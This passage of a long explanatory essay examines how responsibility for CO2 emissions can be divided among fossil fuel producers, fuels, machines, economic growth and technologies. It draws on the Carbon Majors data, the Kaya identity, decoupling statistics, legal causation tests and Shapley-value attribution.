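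The method starts from how much coal, oil and gas each company produced. A barrel of oil releases about 0.4 tonnes of CO2 when it burns, so a company that pumps a million barrels a day is linked to nearly 150 million tonnes a year. Heede then added emissions from each company's own operations, including CO2 from gas it burned off at the well and methane that leaked.

The project is now Carbon Majors, a public database run by the think tank InfluenceMap. Its *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* links 1,436 billion tonnes of emissions since 1854 to 178 producers. Their CO2 makes up 70% of all CO2 released by fossil fuels and cement since 1750. In 2024, 32 companies accounted for more than half of fossil CO2 emissions, down from 38 five years earlier.

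The former Soviet Union accounts for 6.5% of all fossil CO2 emitted since 1750, the largest share of any fossil fuel producer. China's coal industry before 2004 is second, with 5.1%. Well-known oil companies have smaller shares, with Saudi Aramco at 3.7%, Chevron at 3.1% and ExxonMobil at 2.8%. The ten producers with the highest emissions in 2024 were all wholly or mostly state-owned.

Some of these totals depend on corporate history. If one oil company buys another, the database assigns the buyer everything the other company ever produced. The buyer did not cause the emissions from wells it did not yet own, although counting them may be sensible for a court deciding who should pay.

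#### From a company's emissions to heat damage

Two studies from 2025 used the database to connect companies with particular harms. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, the climate scientists Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then again without one company's. The difference is the warming linked to that company. They estimated how much this warming had raised the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region, then used a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate the income lost to the extra heat.

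"Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability" estimates that Chevron's emissions very likely cost the world between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020 through extreme heat. For 111 companies together, the loss was about $28 trillion. The effect of heat on income is probably the least certain part of these estimates, because economists disagree about how much a hot year lowers growth and for how long.

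*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, by Yann Quilcaille and colleagues, calculates how likely each of 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023 would have been in the climate of 1850–1900. About a quarter would have been virtually impossible. The paper then estimates how much each of 180 producers contributed to the change in likelihood. According to InfluenceMap's summary, the emissions of any one of the 14 largest were enough to cause more than 50 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

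Saudi Aramco's 68 billion tonnes of CO2 have warmed the world by about 0.04 °C, at a rate of 0.1 °C for every 180 billion tonnes. Even warming this slight can make a very rare temperature far more likely, which is how one company can account for so many heatwaves. Each company's count may be right by itself, but the counts can't be added together because they overlap. Fourteen companies with 50 heatwaves each would make 700, and the study covered only 213, so the method must attribute the same heatwave to several companies.

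Courts and legislatures have begun to use such work. In May 2025 a German court dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE over the danger from a melting glacier, but accepted that companies could in principle be liable for climate damage. New York has passed a law that requires fossil fuel companies to pay $75 billion and sets a formula for converting each company's output into emissions.

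#### The customers' part

Nearly 90% of the emissions in Carbon Majors come from customers burning what the companies sold. An oil company might fairly object that drivers chose to make their journeys and benefited from them.

InfluenceMap's *About Carbon Majors* says the database focuses on producers because they have profited greatly from the products that contribute most to climate change. Profit is a better reason to make producers pay than to say they caused the emissions, since customers benefited too. A stronger argument for blaming producers is that many customers had little choice. A commuter with a petrol car and no bus service has to buy petrol, while an oil company decides years in advance whether to open a new field.

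The company might also say that if it had left its oil in the ground, somebody else would have sold the same amount. This is partly true. When one producer withdraws, the price rises, so other producers pump more and customers use less. Suppose a 1% rise in price increases other producers' output by 0.4% and cuts demand by 0.2%. For every three barrels the company leaves in the ground, others produce two more, and the world burns one barrel less.

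Cuts by customers are also partly offset. If a group of drivers gives up three barrels, the price falls, and other people burn some of what the drivers saved. With the same figures, the world burns two fewer barrels. In general, if d is the response of demand to price and s the response of supply, a producer who withholds a barrel reduces the amount burned by d/(d + s) of a barrel, and a customer who gives one up reduces it by s/(d + s). The two reductions always add up to one barrel. The figures here are only an illustration, and real estimates vary widely, but producers and customers both affect how much is burned.

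The argument that another seller would have supplied the oil anyway is much weaker for the whole industry than for a single company. No other seller could have replaced Chevron, Saudi Aramco and all the rest together.

### Changing the fuel and changing the machine

A steam engine can run on almost any source of heat, which helps separate the fuel's share of the blame from the engine's. American locomotives and riverboats burned mostly wood until after the Civil War. Nuclear power stations, which produce about 9% of the world's electricity, make steam with uranium and release almost no CO2 while running, so changing the fuel can greatly change the emissions from steam power.

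A steam engine that burns wood uses no fossil fuel but can still warm the planet. Burning wood releases roughly 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat, slightly more than coal. If new trees replace the old ones, they take the carbon back over the following decades, but if farmers plough up the land instead, the CO2 stays in the air and counts as a land-use emission.

Changing the machine but keeping the fuel gives the opposite result, since each kilogram of coal still releases the same amount of CO2. Both comparisons seem to put all the blame on the fuel because they measure the CO2 from each kilogram and not how many kilograms people burn, which also affects the climate.

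In 1800, the world released about 33 million tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels, an amount people now release in less than eight hours. Coal contained as much carbon then as it does now, so the increase must have come from a change in something other than the coal.

Malm similarly objects that coal does nothing until a society mines and burns it, and that most of the world's coal lay unused for nearly all of human history. Investigators of a house fire look for what was different that day. They don't usually blame the oxygen in the air, even though the house could not have burned without it. In Malm's view, the difference in the case of coal was a change in how owners made their profits, and engines were part of that change.

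The objection works against treating coal as a complete explanation, but it doesn't clear coal of blame, because an engine also does nothing without fuel. Coal is also found only in some places, unlike oxygen. Poland built its grid on coal because it had plenty, while Norway had waterfalls for hydropower. The presence of coal explains much of the difference in emissions between such countries, although it can't explain why emissions began to rise when they did.

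### Mining, drilling and refining as technologies

Coal must be mined before it can be burned, and mines are also a technology. Blaming coal may therefore amount to blaming the machines that extract it.

People had collected oil from natural seeps for thousands of years, but in amounts too small to matter. In 1859 Edwin Drake drilled a well at Titusville, Pennsylvania, using a steam engine to pound an iron bit into the rock. Loose ground kept collapsing into the hole, so he drove an iron pipe down first and drilled inside it. The well struck oil at 21 metres, and others soon copied the method. World emissions from oil rose from about 0.4 million tonnes of CO2 in 1860 to 8.2 billion tonnes in 1973.

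Refining mattered almost as much. Early refiners heated crude oil and collected the parts that boiled off at different temperatures, which yielded only as much petrol as the crude already contained. In 1913 the chemist William Burton patented a way to break heavier molecules into lighter ones with heat and pressure. His process roughly doubled the petrol from each barrel, just as Americans were buying cars in large numbers.

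Extraction technology still determines how much fossil fuel is available to burn. Geologists had long known that American shale contained oil, but companies could not extract much of it. Then they learned to drill sideways through the rock and crack it with high-pressure water and sand. American oil production rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million in 2024.

None of these techniques is on Lipsey and colleagues' list of 24 general-purpose technologies, and they probably don't meet Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of one. Drilling has kept improving for more than 150 years and has led to many other inventions, but only a few industries drill wells. Farmers, airlines and hospitals just use the oil. A technology can evidently help to cause enormous harm without being used across the economy.

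Those who blame the listed technologies can reply that fossil fuel extraction depended on them. Steam powered Drake's drill and the pumps in deep coal mines, and modern mines use diesel trucks and electric conveyors. The same machines also created the demand, since few people would have drilled for petrol before there were petrol engines. On this argument, much of the blame that was shifted from engines to fuel, and then to drilling, belongs to the engines.

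Some fossil fuel is burned without being used for energy. Oil often comes up mixed with gas, and where there is no pipeline to take the gas away, companies burn it at the well. This practice, called flaring, has released about 20 billion tonnes of CO2 since 1950.

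## Industrial growth as the cause

Turbines and diesel engines replaced steam pistons, and oil overtook coal for a time, but the world's emissions kept rising throughout. Some people therefore blame economic growth itself. In their view, a richer society makes more steel, heats more rooms and moves more goods, and particular engines and fuels are only the means. They argue that if nobody had invented the petrol engine, people with money to travel would have burned another fuel.

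Industrial growth can account for emissions from blast furnaces and cement kilns, and perhaps from land clearing, as well as from engines. It also fits the differences in emissions among countries. A report on emissions scenarios by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) found that emissions per person in the richest countries approached several hundred times those in the poorest. But rich countries also have more cars and larger grids, so the comparison can't separate the effect of growth from that of the machines that came with it.

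### The Kaya identity

The usual starting point for measuring the effect of growth is the Kaya identity, which takes its name from the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya. The IPCC writes it as:

F = P × (G/P) × (E/G) × (F/E)

F is CO2 emissions, and the four factors on the right are:

- P, population.
- G/P, income per person. G is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.
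- E/G, energy intensity, or the energy an economy uses for each dollar of GDP. It falls when engines waste less fuel, and also when an economy shifts from making steel to selling insurance.
- F/E, carbon intensity, or the CO2 released for each unit of energy. It falls when a country replaces coal with gas, or gas with wind.

The equation is always true, because P, G and E cancel out and leave F = F.

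The table applies it to the world in 1990 and 2023. Emissions come from Friedlingstein and colleagues, and population is calculated by dividing their total emissions by their emissions per person. Energy supply comes from the United Nations, and inflation-adjusted income from the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*.

| Factor | 1990 | 2023 | Multiplied by | Effect on yearly emissions, billion tonnes |
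|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5.33 billion | 8.09 billion | 1.52 | +12.4 |
| Income per person | $6,783 | $11,632 | 1.71 | +16.0 |
| Energy per dollar | 9.6 megajoules | 6.5 megajoules | 0.68 | −11.5 |
| CO2 per megajoule | 65.6 grams | 62.2 grams | 0.95 | −1.6 |
| Fossil CO2 | 22.7 billion tonnes | 38.1 billion tonnes | 1.68 | +15.4 |

The first four multipliers give 1.68 when multiplied together. Logarithms turn them into tonnes, because the logarithms of numbers that multiply together can be added. The natural logarithm of population's multiplier is 0.418 and that of emissions is 0.516. Population's part is therefore 0.418/0.516, or 81%, of the rise of 15.4 billion tonnes. Income's part is 104%, energy intensity's is −75% and carbon intensity's is −10%. (The last column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

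Growth in population and income would together have added about 28 billion tonnes a year to emissions. Lower energy intensity offset about 40% of that, and cleaner energy only about 6%.

The split depends partly on how one measures income. The World Bank series converts incomes at market exchange rates. Koomey's *A look at historical global trends in energy and emissions* instead allows for lower prices in poor countries, which gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as China. It finds that between 1971 and 2016 population and income per person each roughly doubled, energy intensity halved, and carbon intensity hardly changed, so emissions doubled. The IPCC (2007) also found that growth in income and population drove most of the rise in emissions in the last three decades of the twentieth century.

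The carbon intensity of energy has changed little over longer periods too. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world economy has grown 14-fold in 75 years and energy demand sixfold. Fossil CO2 emissions grew about 6.5-fold between 1950 and 2024, roughly in line with energy use.

The IPCC scenarios report extends the calculation back to the mid-nineteenth century. World output grew by about 3% a year, 1% from population and 2% from income per person. Energy intensity fell by 1% a year and carbon intensity by 0.3%, which left emissions growing by 1.7%. Fossil CO2 alone grew twice as fast, by 3.4% a year between 1850 and 1990. The IPCC's figure is lower, probably because it includes CO2 from burning wood, which was already large in 1850.

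The case against growth is slightly weaker when the years since 1990 are divided into shorter periods, because CO2 emissions rose at very different rates while GDP growth barely changed. According to the data used in the table, world GDP grew by 2.9% a year in the 1990s, 3.0% from 2000 to 2010 and 2.8% from 2010 to 2023, while emissions grew by 1.2%, 2.7% and 1.0% a year. Most of the difference came from energy intensity, which fell by about 1.5% a year in the first and last periods but only 0.5% in the 2000s, when China was rapidly building steelworks and coal-fired power stations. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries would make growth in the 2000s look faster, which would explain part of the difference in emissions growth but probably not all of it.

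### Why the identity does not identify a cause

Emissions also equal the number of umbrellas in the world times the emissions per umbrella, however many umbrellas there are. If people owned twice as many umbrellas in 2023 as in 1990, the same logarithmic calculation would attribute more than the whole rise in emissions to umbrellas. Income is a much more plausible cause than umbrellas, but the reasons to think so have to come from outside the equation.

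The factors also affect one another. In an example from the blog post *the global kaya identity* (2014), by an author of that year's IPCC report, a 1% rise in income also lowers energy intensity, perhaps because richer people buy newer equipment, so emissions rise by less than 1%. Income also affects how many children people have, and new technology can raise income and save energy at the same time. The IPCC scenarios report therefore warns against treating the four factors as independent or as fundamental causes.

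If income per person had stayed at its 1990 level and the other three factors had changed as they did, emissions in 2023 would have been 22 billion tonnes, slightly less than in 1990. But if people had stayed that poor, they would probably have had more children, kept their old lorries longer and built fewer solar panels, so the other factors would probably have changed differently too.

The same difficulty arises when people use the identity to set a limit on future growth. *Confronting the Kaya Identity with Investment and Capital Stocks* (2011) describes a country that plans to cut its emissions per dollar by 90% between 2010 and 2050. By the identity, it can meet its climate goals only if its economy grows by no more than 1.7% a year. At that rate the economy would double in 40 years, which fits a goal of cutting emissions by 80%. But the limit assumes that emissions per dollar will fall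 by the same amount however fast the economy grows. A faster-growing country may replace its power stations sooner, or it may add new ones and keep the old.

Recessions provide better evidence that growth causes emissions. The financial crisis of 2008 began with bad mortgages and had little to do with engines or fuels. In 2009 world income per person fell by 2.5%, and CSIRO estimates that fossil emissions fell by 1.5%. People owned almost the same machines as the year before but used them less. Emissions fell more in 2020, but that fall is harder to interpret because governments had restricted travel directly.

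### Economies that grow while emissions fall

Economists call it decoupling when an economy grows faster than its emissions. Decoupling is relative if emissions still rise and absolute if they fall.

Absolute decoupling has become more common. CSIRO reports that 40 economies cut their fossil CO2 emissions significantly while growing in the decade from 2016 to 2025, up from 22 in the decade before. Those 40 economies produce 26% of current fossil emissions. Over the shorter period since 2019, 59 economies have decoupled, though some of those trends may be due to chance.

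The share of emissions has not grown as quickly as the number of countries. A year earlier, the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025) counted 35 countries for 2015 to 2024, accounting for about 27% of emissions. Therefore, either most of the countries added since were small emitters, or some larger emitters dropped out.

Globally, decoupling has so far been only relative. Total CO2 emissions, including those from land use, grew by an average of 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before. In 2025, energy supply rose by 1.7% and CO2 emissions from energy by 1.1%, according to the Energy Institute.

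These results refute the claim that a growing economy must emit more each year, but they don't show that growth has stopped adding to emissions. If a country cuts its CO2 per dollar by 4% and its economy grows by 2%, its emissions fall by about 2%. Without the growth they would have fallen by about 4%, provided CO2 per dollar had still fallen by the same amount.

### Emissions in imported goods

A country can also lower its territorial emissions by importing goods it used to make. Suppose it closes steelworks that made 5 million tonnes of steel a year and released 2 tonnes of CO2 for each tonne of steel. Its territorial emissions fall by 10 million tonnes a year, but if it imports the same amount of steel from equally polluting works, global emissions don't fall.

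Consumption-based accounts correct for this by subtracting the emissions from producing a country's exports and adding those from producing its imports. Glen Peters and colleagues estimated in 2011 that net transfers of emissions from developing to rich countries through trade grew from 0.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 1990 to 1.6 billion in 2008. The increase was larger than the cuts that rich countries had promised under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol.

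The corrected figures, which require detailed trade statistics, still have gaps. Countries without good enough data produce about 3% of the world's emissions, according to Our World in Data's *Share of global CO₂ consumption-based emissions*. The accounts also count emissions from international flights and shipping, including the ship that brings the steel, only in the world total and not under any country.

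Even so, moving factories abroad doesn't explain most of the recent decoupling. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), a study by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a British think tank, covers 113 countries with more than 97% of the world's GDP. It uses consumption-based emissions, which include those from making imported goods. National Sustainability News' *Global economy decouples emissions from growth* reports that the number of countries with absolute decoupling rose from 32 in 2006–2015 to 43 after 2015. Their share of world GDP rose from just over 38% to more than 46%, according to ECIU's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*.

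The 92% in that title includes countries such as China and India, where emissions have risen, but more slowly than the economy. An economy that grows by 5% while its emissions grow by 4% counts as decoupled by this measure, although it warms the planet faster each year.

### Green growth and degrowth

Supporters of green growth expect cleaner technology to reduce emissions while incomes keep rising. Supporters of degrowth think this will be too slow and want rich countries to produce less of some goods.

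Both sides can cite the decoupling figures. John Lang of ECIU, who co-wrote the study, told National Sustainability News that the figures contradict the idea that the world can't cut emissions without cutting growth. He accepts that global emissions are still rising, though much more slowly than ten years ago.

In *Is green growth happening?* (2023), Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel studied 11 rich countries that had cut their consumption-based emissions while their economies grew between 2013 and 2019. At the rates achieved, these countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95%. In that time they would release 27 times their fair share, based on population, of the CO2 that the world could still emit while keeping warming to 1.5 °C.

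The figure of 220 years is consistent with Global Carbon Project data, which show that fossil emissions in developed countries fell by about 1.5% a year between 2015 and 2024. At that pace, a 95% cut would take about 200 years. But extending a past rate for two centuries gives a weak forecast, especially when solar power and electric cars are spreading quickly. The comparison with fair shares depends on an ethical choice about how to divide the remaining carbon budget, and on the 1.5 °C target, which is now almost out of reach for everyone. CSIRO puts the remaining budget for an even chance of meeting that target at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of current emissions.

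Less strict targets give both sides more room because emissions can fall more slowly. To reach net zero by 2050, the world would have to cut emissions by about 1.7 billion tonnes every year, according to the Global Carbon Project, which is about as much as they fell in the pandemic year of 2020. This path would limit warming to about 1.7 °C. The remaining budget for 2 °C is 1,035 billion tonnes, which would allow emissions to fall by 0.9 billion tonnes a year and reach zero in about 48 years.

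The Kaya factors show how much faster technology would have to improve. Between 2010 and 2023, CO2 per dollar of world output fell by 1.8% a year. The table gives the fall needed in the first year of each path, assuming fossil and land-use emissions fall at the same rate.

| Path | World economy grows by 2.8% | World economy does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Net zero by 2050 (about 1.7 °C) | 6.5% | 4% |
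| Net zero in about 48 years (2 °C) | 4.7% | 2% |

Ending growth would make either path easier, and for 2 °C the present rate of improvement would almost be enough at first. But hardly anyone wants India or Nigeria to stop growing. If rich countries alone stopped growing, world growth might fall by about one percentage point. That would close between a fifth and a third of the gap between the present and required rates of improvement, and technology would have to close the rest.

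A supporter of degrowth could object that this calculation treats all production alike, when cutting back on flights and large cars saves far more CO2 per dollar than cutting back on haircuts or schools. The objection is fair, but supporters of green growth can tax flights too. The calculation also assumes that a shrinking economy would improve its technology as fast as a growing one.

Some economists have hoped that growth would solve the problem, expecting pollution to rise with income at first and then fall as people become willing to pay for cleaner air. The IPCC scenarios report described this pattern as well established for soot and sulphur, which harm people nearby, but disputed for greenhouse gases. It attributed the levelling-off of CO2 emissions in some rich countries to ordinary market changes rather than a willingness to pay for a stable climate.

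### Soviet growth without capitalists

Critics of growth often mean capitalist growth, in which private owners compete for profit. In *Forum on Fossil Capital Part 3*, Rose (2023) summarizes Malm as arguing that, in the cotton industry, capital brought about steam power and not the reverse. The Soviet Union is a useful test of this view because it had almost no private industry for most of its history.

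The Soviet Union still released a great deal of CO2. InfluenceMap's *Former Soviet Union (1900-1991)* links 135 billion tonnes of emissions to the country's coal, oil and gas, though customers abroad burned some of the fuel. In 1990 it used 16% of the world's energy, according to the United Nations. This was about 190 gigajoules per person, compared with roughly 165 in France and 150 in Britain, where people were much richer. *The Soviet Experiment with Empire* (2025) finds that Soviet energy use rose consistently relative to American use from 1947 until 1991.

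Soviet planners judged factories mainly by output, and fuel was so cheap that managers had little reason to save it. Residents of many flats couldn't turn down their radiators, so they opened the windows in winter. The Carnegie Endowment (1997) reports that Russia used about three times as much energy per dollar of GDP as the United States in 1996. The size of the gap is uncertain because Russian output was hard to value in dollars, and some estimates for 1985 put Soviet energy intensity only 30% above America's.

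After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its industry collapsed. Its 15 successor states used 30% less energy in 2000 than the Soviet Union had in 1990, and still used 18% less in 2023. CSIRO associates the break-up with a 3.3% drop in the world's fossil emissions. By 1998 Russia's emissions were 24% below their 1991 level, according to edie's *world carbon emissions fall while economy expands*.

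Farming shrank as well. People ate less meat, and plants grew back on abandoned fields and took up carbon. The University of Copenhagen's *Soviet collapse saved the atmosphere from 7 billion tonnes of CO2* (2019) puts the resulting reduction in greenhouse gases between 1992 and 2011 at 7.6 billion tonnes or more. Russia now aims to keep its 2035 emissions at 65–67% of the 1990 level, which is higher than its emissions today, according to CCPI's *Russian Federation*.

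Emissions fell mainly because factories closed and people became poorer, which is strong evidence that output matters whoever owns the factories. The economic system also affected how much CO2 was emitted per dollar of output. In 1998, almost a decade after Poland began moving to a market economy, its emissions fell by 9.7% while its economy grew by 6%. Part of that fall probably came from closing or modernising wasteful plants, which a country can do only once.

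Malm could answer that the Soviet Union was trying to catch up with capitalist rivals and used machines that capitalist firms had developed. For example, American engineers helped design the steelworks at Magnitogorsk. This is a reasonable argument about how fossil fuel use began. But once the machines existed, a state without capitalists could burn as much coal as one with them, so capitalist growth can't be the only kind at fault.

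### Printing presses and computers

The IPCC scenarios report concludes that advances in knowledge and technology may be the most important cause of growth in the long run, ahead of capital and labour. If growth is to blame for climate change, the blame would then extend to every technology that made people richer, including those that burn almost no fuel.

Suppose, for example, that computers added 0.3 percentage points a year to the growth of world income per person between 1990 and 2023. Income per person grew by about 1.6% a year, so computers would have caused nearly a fifth of that growth. A fifth of the 16 billion tonnes attributed to income in the Kaya table is about 3 billion tonnes a year, roughly as much as all the world's gas-fired power stations release. Only a small part of this would come from the electricity that computers use, and most would come from the cars, flights and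 larger houses that people bought with their extra income.

An estimate of the emissions caused by computers would also have to count the emissions they prevent. Computers control car engines, plan delivery routes and help engineers design wind turbines, all of which reduce the energy or carbon needed for a dollar of output. Nobody knows the net effect on emissions, and AI would raise the same difficulty if it makes economies grow faster.

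Population accounts for 12.4 billion tonnes in the table. By the same reasoning, vaccines, sewers and fertiliser would be to blame for the emissions of everyone they kept alive, which is an even stranger result.

The history of printing suggests that economic growth alone does not explain the rise in fossil CO2 emissions. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that European cities with a printing press by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one. Yet three and a half centuries after Gutenberg began printing, the world's fossil CO2 emissions were still a tiny fraction of today's. Printing may have made people richer for generations while adding very little fossil carbon to the air. Nineteenth-century growth was different because people had learned to use coal on a much larger scale.

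Someone who blames growth could accept that printing, computers and vaccines each bear a share of the blame. Every technology that raised output would then have contributed to climate change, and blaming a technology would no longer help distinguish dangerous technologies from harmless ones. Alternatively, they could blame growth as a whole rather than any particular technology. Steam power would then be no more to blame than printing, which is hard to believe because steam engines ran on coal.

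A compromise is to blame each technology only for the carbon-heavy growth it caused. Printing would then get a small share of the blame and steam a large one. But the difference would come from the coal that steam engines burned and helped others burn, so this compromise puts the blame back on particular machines and fuels.

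## How to divide a tonne of carbon dioxide among its causes

Much of the disagreement about the five candidates comes from attribution rules rather than facts. Some people attribute emissions from coal-fired electricity to steam because they blame the machine that burns the fuel, while others attribute them to electrification because they blame the energy carrier that customers bought. Those who blame fossil fuels trace the carbon back to the ground, and those who blame growth rely partly on a guess about what people would have burned without petrol engines.

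Courts have long faced similar problems, usually over fires and polluted rivers, and legal scholars have worked out some of the rules in detail.

### The but-for test

The but-for test asks whether an effect would have happened without a given cause. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as by far the most common explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort law, which covers civil wrongs. The test is appealing because it identifies whatever made a difference to the outcome.

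Under the test, a cause is to blame for the difference between actual emissions and what emissions would have been without it. Suppose a power station emits a tonne of CO2. If its customers would otherwise have run their own steam engines and emitted 0.6 tonnes, the grid is to blame for 0.4 tonnes.

The test fails when something else would have done the same harm. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, give the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire passes the test, so the house seems to have burned down without a cause. The same thing happens if one fire destroys the house before the other arrives.

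Power stations can have substitutes too. Suppose two utilities compete to supply a town, and each plans the same coal-fired station. The winner's station emits the CO2, but its rival's would have emitted just as much, so the winner is not to blame under the but-for test. An oil company makes a similar argument when it says that somebody else would have sold the oil. If every machine has a ready substitute that is just as dirty, no machine is to blame under this test when each is judged separately.

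Some defenders of the test describe the harm more precisely, for example as the destruction of a house by two fires, so that both fires become necessary. Wright and Puppe object that this could make anything a cause. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary too. Describing the harm as "a tonne from this particular chimney" has the same flaw, because a tonne from the rival's chimney would have warmed the planet equally.

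The test is also incomplete until someone specifies the alternative. In *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, Lando and Schweizer (2021) discuss the owner of a cricket field who should have built a ten-foot wall but built a nine-foot one. A ball flies over at more than ten feet and causes damage that would have happened even with a ten-foot wall, but not without the cricket field. For electrification, the alternative could be no grid at all or a grid that runs on hydroelectric and nuclear power. Someone who has the cleaner grid in mind is blaming the choice of coal rather than electrification itself.

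But-for charges often don't add up to the harm. With the two fires, they total zero. They can also total more than the harm. In Lando and Schweizer's numerical example, two firms emit 15 and 25 units of pollution, and the damage is the square of the total, or 1,600. Without the smaller polluter, the damage would have been 625, so its charge is 975. Without the larger one, it would have been 225, so its charge is 1,375. The charges total 2,350, far more than the damage.

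### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a broader rule, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, something is a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the effect but would not have been enough without it. Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré had used the idea in 1959, and Ingeborg Puppe arrived at it separately in Germany in 1980. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's account the most successful and influential recent work on the subject.

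Under this test, both of the merged fires are causes. Each fire, together with oxygen, dry fuel, a suitable wind and a standing house, was enough to cause the destruction, and without that fire the rest of the set was not enough. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down is not a cause, because its set lacks a standing house.

The NESS test also covers causes that were neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. Lando and Schweizer mention three people who push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough. Each person counts as a cause, because each was a necessary member of a pair that could have pushed the car over.

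In the case of the two utilities, the winner's station caused the emissions, because its coal, boiler and grid were together enough to produce them and its rival never built anything. Wright and Puppe treat what the rival would have built as a separate matter. In law, a defendant may escape liability because the victim would have been just as badly off anyway, but this limits responsibility and does not change what caused the harm. Likewise, steam engines caused the emissions from the coal they burned, even if the air would hold as much CO2 today had nobody invented them.

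The NESS test shows only whether something is a cause, not how much of the tonne to assign to it. Everything in the supply chain from the coal to the customer can pass the test for the same tonne, and so can the oxygen in the furnace.

Wright and Puppe disagree about whether some small contributors are causes. Suppose an ice sheet starts to collapse once people have released 500 billion tonnes of CO2 (an invented threshold), and that power stations have released 550 billion tonnes and internal combustion engines 370 billion. The power stations' emissions were enough by themselves, and the engines' were neither enough nor necessary. Under Wright's approach, the engines are still a cause, because the power stations released at least 130 billion tonnes, and that amount reaches the threshold only with the engines' 370 billion added. Puppe rejects counting only 130 billion tonnes from the power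 stations, because that leaves out most of what they actually released.

### When causes multiply

A yes-or-no answer can't divide a tonne of carbon dioxide among its causes, and some causes may have no true shares to find. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued this about genes and environment in 1974. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks shows how much of the wall he built. If one man mixes mortar and the other lays bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show how much of the wall each man built.

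The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the point in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). Two forces on an object add together, so it makes sense to ask how much of the object's acceleration came from each. When causes interact in other ways, there may be no answer to how much each contributed.

The emissions from using electricity equal the kilowatt-hours used times the CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour. The table gives the yearly emissions of a small and a large refrigerator on two grids.

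| Grid | Refrigerator using 200 kWh | Refrigerator using 400 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2 kg | 4 kg |
| India | 139 kg | 278 kg |

Suppose a family moves from Norway to India and replaces its small refrigerator with a large one. The family's emissions rise by 276 kilograms. If it buys the large refrigerator before moving, the purchase adds 2 kilograms and the move adds 274. If it moves first, the move adds 137 and the purchase adds 139. The larger refrigerator is therefore responsible for less than 1% or about half of the increase, depending on the order.

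Averaging the two orders attributes 70.5 kilograms to the refrigerator, while the logarithmic method used with the Kaya identity attributes 39. The shares add up to 276 kilograms under both methods, and no measurement of the refrigerators or the grids could show that one method is right and the other wrong.

A common way around the problem is to explain differences within a group instead of dividing a single result. Lewontin objected that the answer then depends on who is in the group. All the variation in refrigerator emissions comes from how much electricity the refrigerators use if the group is Indian households on the same grid, but from the grid if it is households in different countries with identical refrigerators. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) accepts that one factor may explain more of the variation across a population, but reports wide agreement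 that in a single case it makes no sense to give special credit to either of two entangled causes.

Lewontin makes an exception for causes whose effects add up, as the CO2 from separate fires does. A tonne from a car and a tonne from a power station make two tonnes, so it is reasonable to say how much of the world's CO2 came from each fuel or each kind of machine. It is harder to divide one fire's CO2 among the fuel, the boiler and the grid.

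Lawyers often have to divide responsibility anyway. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines the different things people may mean when they call one cause more important than another, and asks whether courts could divide responsibility on that basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strength of the causal connection is already one factor, alongside fault, in dividing liability for some civil wrongs. Such a division can be fair or useful even if it doesn't measure anything in nature.

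### The Shapley value of a power station

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced what is now the best-known mathematical rule for dividing a joint result. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's share as the amount that player can be expected to add to a randomly formed group. This is the average of what the player adds on joining when players join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

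For n contributors, the share of contributor i is

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. S has s members, and v(S) is the amount that group would emit by itself. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

A tonne of carbon dioxide from a power station can be divided among coal, steam and electrification by adding them one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. If all three are needed, nothing is emitted until the last one is added, so the last one accounts for the whole tonne. Each comes last in two of the six orders, so its average share is a third of a tonne.

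Now suppose that coal and steam would have emitted 0.6 tonnes without electrification, because people would have run more steam engines. No other pair, and no contributor alone, would have emitted anything.

| Order of joining | Coal adds | Steam adds | Electrification adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, steam, electrification | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Steam, coal, electrification | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Coal, electrification, steam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
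| Electrification, coal, steam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steam, electrification, coal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Electrification, steam, coal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Average (total divided by 6) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

If coal and steam would instead have emitted 1.2 tonnes without electrification, electrification adds −0.2 tonnes in each of the top two rows, and its average is −0.4/6, or −0.07 tonnes. Coal and steam each get (1.2 + 1 + 1)/6, or 0.53 tonnes. In general, if coal and steam would have emitted x tonnes without electrification, electrification gets (1 − x)/3 and each of the others gets (2 + x)/6.

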